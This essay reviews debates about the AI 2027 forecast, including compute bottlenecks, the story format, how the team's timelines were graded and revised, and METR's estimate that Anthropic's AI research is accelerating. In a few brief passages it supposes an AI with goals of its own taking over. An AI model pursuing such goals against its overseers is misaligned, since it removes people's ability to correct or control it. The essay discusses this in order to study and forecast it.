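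Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at everything that would otherwise slow research down, and it works thirty times as fast. Even if AIs were only as good as people at Newman's ten difficult activities, they would do them thirty times as fast, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000.

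Newman accepted this, and in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had arrived. But he also noted that if a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, people will have to build something close to general superhuman intelligence without that researcher's help, which might take longer than he had thought. Greenblatt's definition therefore moves the bottlenecks to the years before the milestone, when only weaker AI can help.

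Greenblatt thought the more important limit was computing power. Experiments need chips, and having more researchers, human or artificial, does not create more of them. A better researcher could learn more from the same chips, and he guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses them about ten times as well as the median one. The forecast's superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best employee, so it would use chips 10 × 10 = 100 times as well as that employee. He acknowledged that this looks aggressive but saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range.

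No one has observed a researcher at that level, so the estimate is an extrapolation well beyond the data. Greenblatt himself thought the speed-ups in AI 2027 were too high, though he also thought its estimates of how long people alone would need were somewhat too long, which partly offsets the high speed-ups. Overall, he expected a somewhat slower intelligence explosion than the scenario's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. The AI Futures Project endorsed his reply to Newman and quoted it at length, but the quoted part did not include this view.

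Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, though he admitted that his intuition might be wrong. One commenter asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 mediocre researchers who think a hundred times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind OpenAI, even with the same chips, so one with faster and better researchers should pull far ahead. Newman found this helpful but remained worried about the parts of the work that are neither thinking nor coding. The companies themselves don't treat the outcome as certain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but describes AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable".

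### The case for and against a story

Roose's worry about missing "more boring outcomes" applied to the form of AI 2027, not its content. He also wrote that critics might find such fiction better at spooking people than educating them.

Kokotajlo defended the story format on Hard Fork, saying it forces forecasters to think about everything at once. Most forecasts give a date for a milestone, which lets the forecaster ignore what governments, rival companies and the AI itself would be doing in the meantime. Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about AI taking over without working out how it would happen. A concrete story also gives critics particular events to disagree with, and it feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. The team wrote a complete scenario, scrapped it and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments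 and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They compare the result to a war game about Taiwan, which is useful to military planners even though no real war would follow it exactly.

Detail makes a story useful, but it also makes the story unlikely to come true as written. Lifland put the chance that an AI would have the particular goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%, and those goals are one detail among hundreds. He also said that an author who always picks the likeliest next event will write a history that is too normal. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month leaves it out. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few wild events.

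The same reasoning also supports Roose, although he feared the opposite. The AI Futures Project's round-up gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 66%, and any of them could delay AI. A story told one likely step at a time leaves out all the delays, so it tends to reach superintelligence earlier than its authors expect. Delay may be the most important of the boring outcomes that the scenario misses.

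A story is also harder to revise than a table of numbers. Lifland said that moving the events of AI 2027 to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team recalled that by the time their views had shifted, it was too late to rewrite everything, "so we just published it anyway". AI 2027 kept the year in its title but noted in its first footnote that the team's medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story.

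Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, as calling attempts to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the AI 2027 team emphasized its forecasting credentials while a very specific narrative obscured the actual research. On Hard Fork, Kokotajlo heard a version of her argument, that a vivid account of a frightening future could help bring it about.

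Kokotajlo said that he was "quite worried about that as well". He feared that AI 2027 might encourage companies to race, or give someone ideas about how to seize control of a superintelligence. He gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly credited Yudkowsky with drawing so much attention to AGI that it was now arriving faster. Kokotajlo had decided to publish anyway because he thought the alternative, quiet negotiation among a few well-placed people, was "kind of doomed". He said he was gambling that enough people would react in the right way.

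AI 2027 also states in a footnote that its authors are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Huang was concerned about the story's effect, which could differ from what they intended. Nobody has measured whether AI 2027 made readers more cautious or more eager to race. Kokotajlo has since presented AI 2040: Plan A on a Lawfare podcast as a policy recommendation for delaying superintelligence. It describes what he and his co-authors want to happen, which partly answers Huang, who wanted people to think of the future as something they choose.

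### The debate in June 2026

On 19 June, Hard Fork (2026) released a live recording of the podcast from the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco, with Kokotajlo as a returning guest. The other guest was Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton and a co-author of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Kapoor argued that AI will spread through society as other technologies have, while Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration is imminent.

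The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to. In AI 2027, the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, before most of the economy has adopted the AI. Hospitals and law firms could be as slow as Kapoor expects without holding it up. Slow adoption could matter, however, if it discouraged investment. The policy writer Anton Leicht had argued in 2025 that investors will pay for ever larger data centres only if AI is already succeeding in the wider economy. The AI Futures Project answered that the explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for that long. It noted that Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product.

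That answer is plausible for one year. It is much weaker for the five years that Kokotajlo also considers possible, because investors would then want to see revenue, which depends on how fast people adopt AI. Kapoor's argument therefore matters more if the acceleration is slower.

Roose said at the event that much of the scenario had already come true. In June 2026 that could be true only of its opening chapters, in which AI agents get steadily better at coding and begin to speed up research. The steps that Autor and Newman doubted come later, starting in March 2027.

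## The forecast's dates against events since 2025

Roose wrote that the AI 2027 team expected AI to surpass people within two to three years, and he quoted Kokotajlo's "the end of 2027 or so". The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, though most people would take it as the date the team expected. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was later.

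A forecast's mode, the single most likely year, can be earlier than its median, the year when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 30% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 35%. It reaches 55% in 2028, which is the median. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think superhuman AI will probably arrive later. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because the event can come only a little sooner than expected but can be delayed for decades.

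Eight days after the column, Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork that he saw a 50% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. At the whiteboard he had dated them to early 2027, and the column did not give the odds. A footnote on the website gave the later medians, but the AI Futures Project did not add a plain statement to the introduction until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the column. It said it did so "to prevent misunderstandings".

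### The pace so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which a preliminary analysis in July raised to about 75%. They judged most of the other predictions to be on pace.

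The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the forecast. Its valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The story has a company worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two.

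Some grades depend on which version of the prediction is used. METR's time horizons for coding have grown at 104% of the pace that the team's April 2025 model implies for a scenario as fast as AI 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the team shared widely, which contained an error. The February finding that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted cast more doubt on the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of this speedup for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the beginning.

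The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider worse indicators. They graded their own work, but they don't seem to have chosen the most flattering average, since they put the lowest of the three figures in the headline. A bigger problem is that they had to estimate some outcomes themselves, such as how much AI sped up research in 2025, which outsiders can't look up as easily as OpenAI's revenue.

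In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those figures become 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and they adjusted the 65% estimate for this to get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

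This arithmetic assumes a steady pace, but the scenario predicts that progress will accelerate. The AI Futures Project describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. A good grade for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that 2027 will go as described.

Most other forecasters did worse over the same period. Todd compared several groups in October 2026 and found that nearly all had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year, and it did so in April. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a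 problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes his overall estimate, that events have moved at 70–90% of the predicted pace, from the team's own August update, so it isn't independent. A forecast that leans towards fast progress will also look good in any period when almost all other forecasts were too slow.

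Roose's remark that the AI tools of spring 2025 could barely order a burrito was a fair description of personal assistants, which went on struggling much as the scenario predicted. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people took up such tools. The remark was a poor guide to progress in coding agents, which mattered to the forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. The scenario had predicted that assistants would struggle in public while specialised coding agents changed their profession out of public view.

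### Later, then earlier again

The team has changed its own dates by more than the grades would lead a reader to expect. Its forecasts now use a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is similar but not identical to the scenario's superhuman coder.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
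|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By the winter after publication, Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of automated coding by a date about two years later than the one he had given on Hard Fork. By August 2026, he had returned to his original estimate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the first move back. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so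 his impression of one model accounts for a sizeable part of the roughly year-and-a-half shift.

The August revision added a method that depends less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast. He thought that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. At that rate, the extra speed would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, reaching 19 in May 2028.

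The weak point is the starting speed-up. A METR study had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 times on average in an internal survey. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, a starting speed-up of 4 gives a date of about September 2027, and 1.2 gives about May 2029.

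Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that this method, the time horizons and a third method based on revenue all gave similar dates. They were still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which shows that a forecast with a median of 2030 can still include a real chance of 2027. They also said that all these forecasts assume companies go as fast as the technology allows.

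### METR's estimate and the November update

The largest revision followed within three months and came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

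Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main published measurement, and it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

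METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Even those who saw that evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, but still considers the central finding significant. AP (2026)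 told a general audience that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before. That summary is fair but, like "2027 or so", leaves out a wide range.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which rounds to their figure. The same calculation with METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4.

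*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a factor of 1.7 or 2 implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the acceleration, and Cotra estimates that it must be improving two to three times as fast. Better software in turn requires researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

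Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. The match would be more convincing if such reports had been more accurate in the past. Anthropic's earlier survey gave a far higher figure than METR's study of programmers. METR suspects its own figure was too low, but that may not explain the whole gap.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of AI 2027. A cruder comparison would put Anthropic about two months ahead. The scenario treats algorithms as about half of AI progress, so for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve about 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain reaches that rate around January 2027, when its AI goes from doubling the pace of algorithmic progress to tripling it. Both estimates place the measure that had looked most disappointing in February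 ahead of the scenario.

This was unlikely under their own model, which put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The update defines the superhuman AI researcher milestone more loosely than the scenario did, as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team in the world without AI.

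They reached this forecast using several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also reran their old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves the least weight, since such futures had been very unlikely under the same model. Most of the other methods rely on Anthropic's figures, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. They wrote that they had published quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

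Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks that progress is speeding up, but he disagrees with them about the odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as one possibility.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised by METR's findings than by how many people they surprised. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended the possibility of very fast progress in his reply to Newman, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He explains that outsiders might have missed the change because someone judging by public models alone could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration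 is clear only if one includes the models Anthropic has kept to itself.

The condition about a deliberate slowdown soon became relevant. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is six weeks, but research continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that the delay would set back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate.

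Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, and said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. Lifland estimates from his modelling that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later than otherwise. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends requiring by law, would delay it by about two months. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait, because two months would barely change a forecast of some time in 2027.
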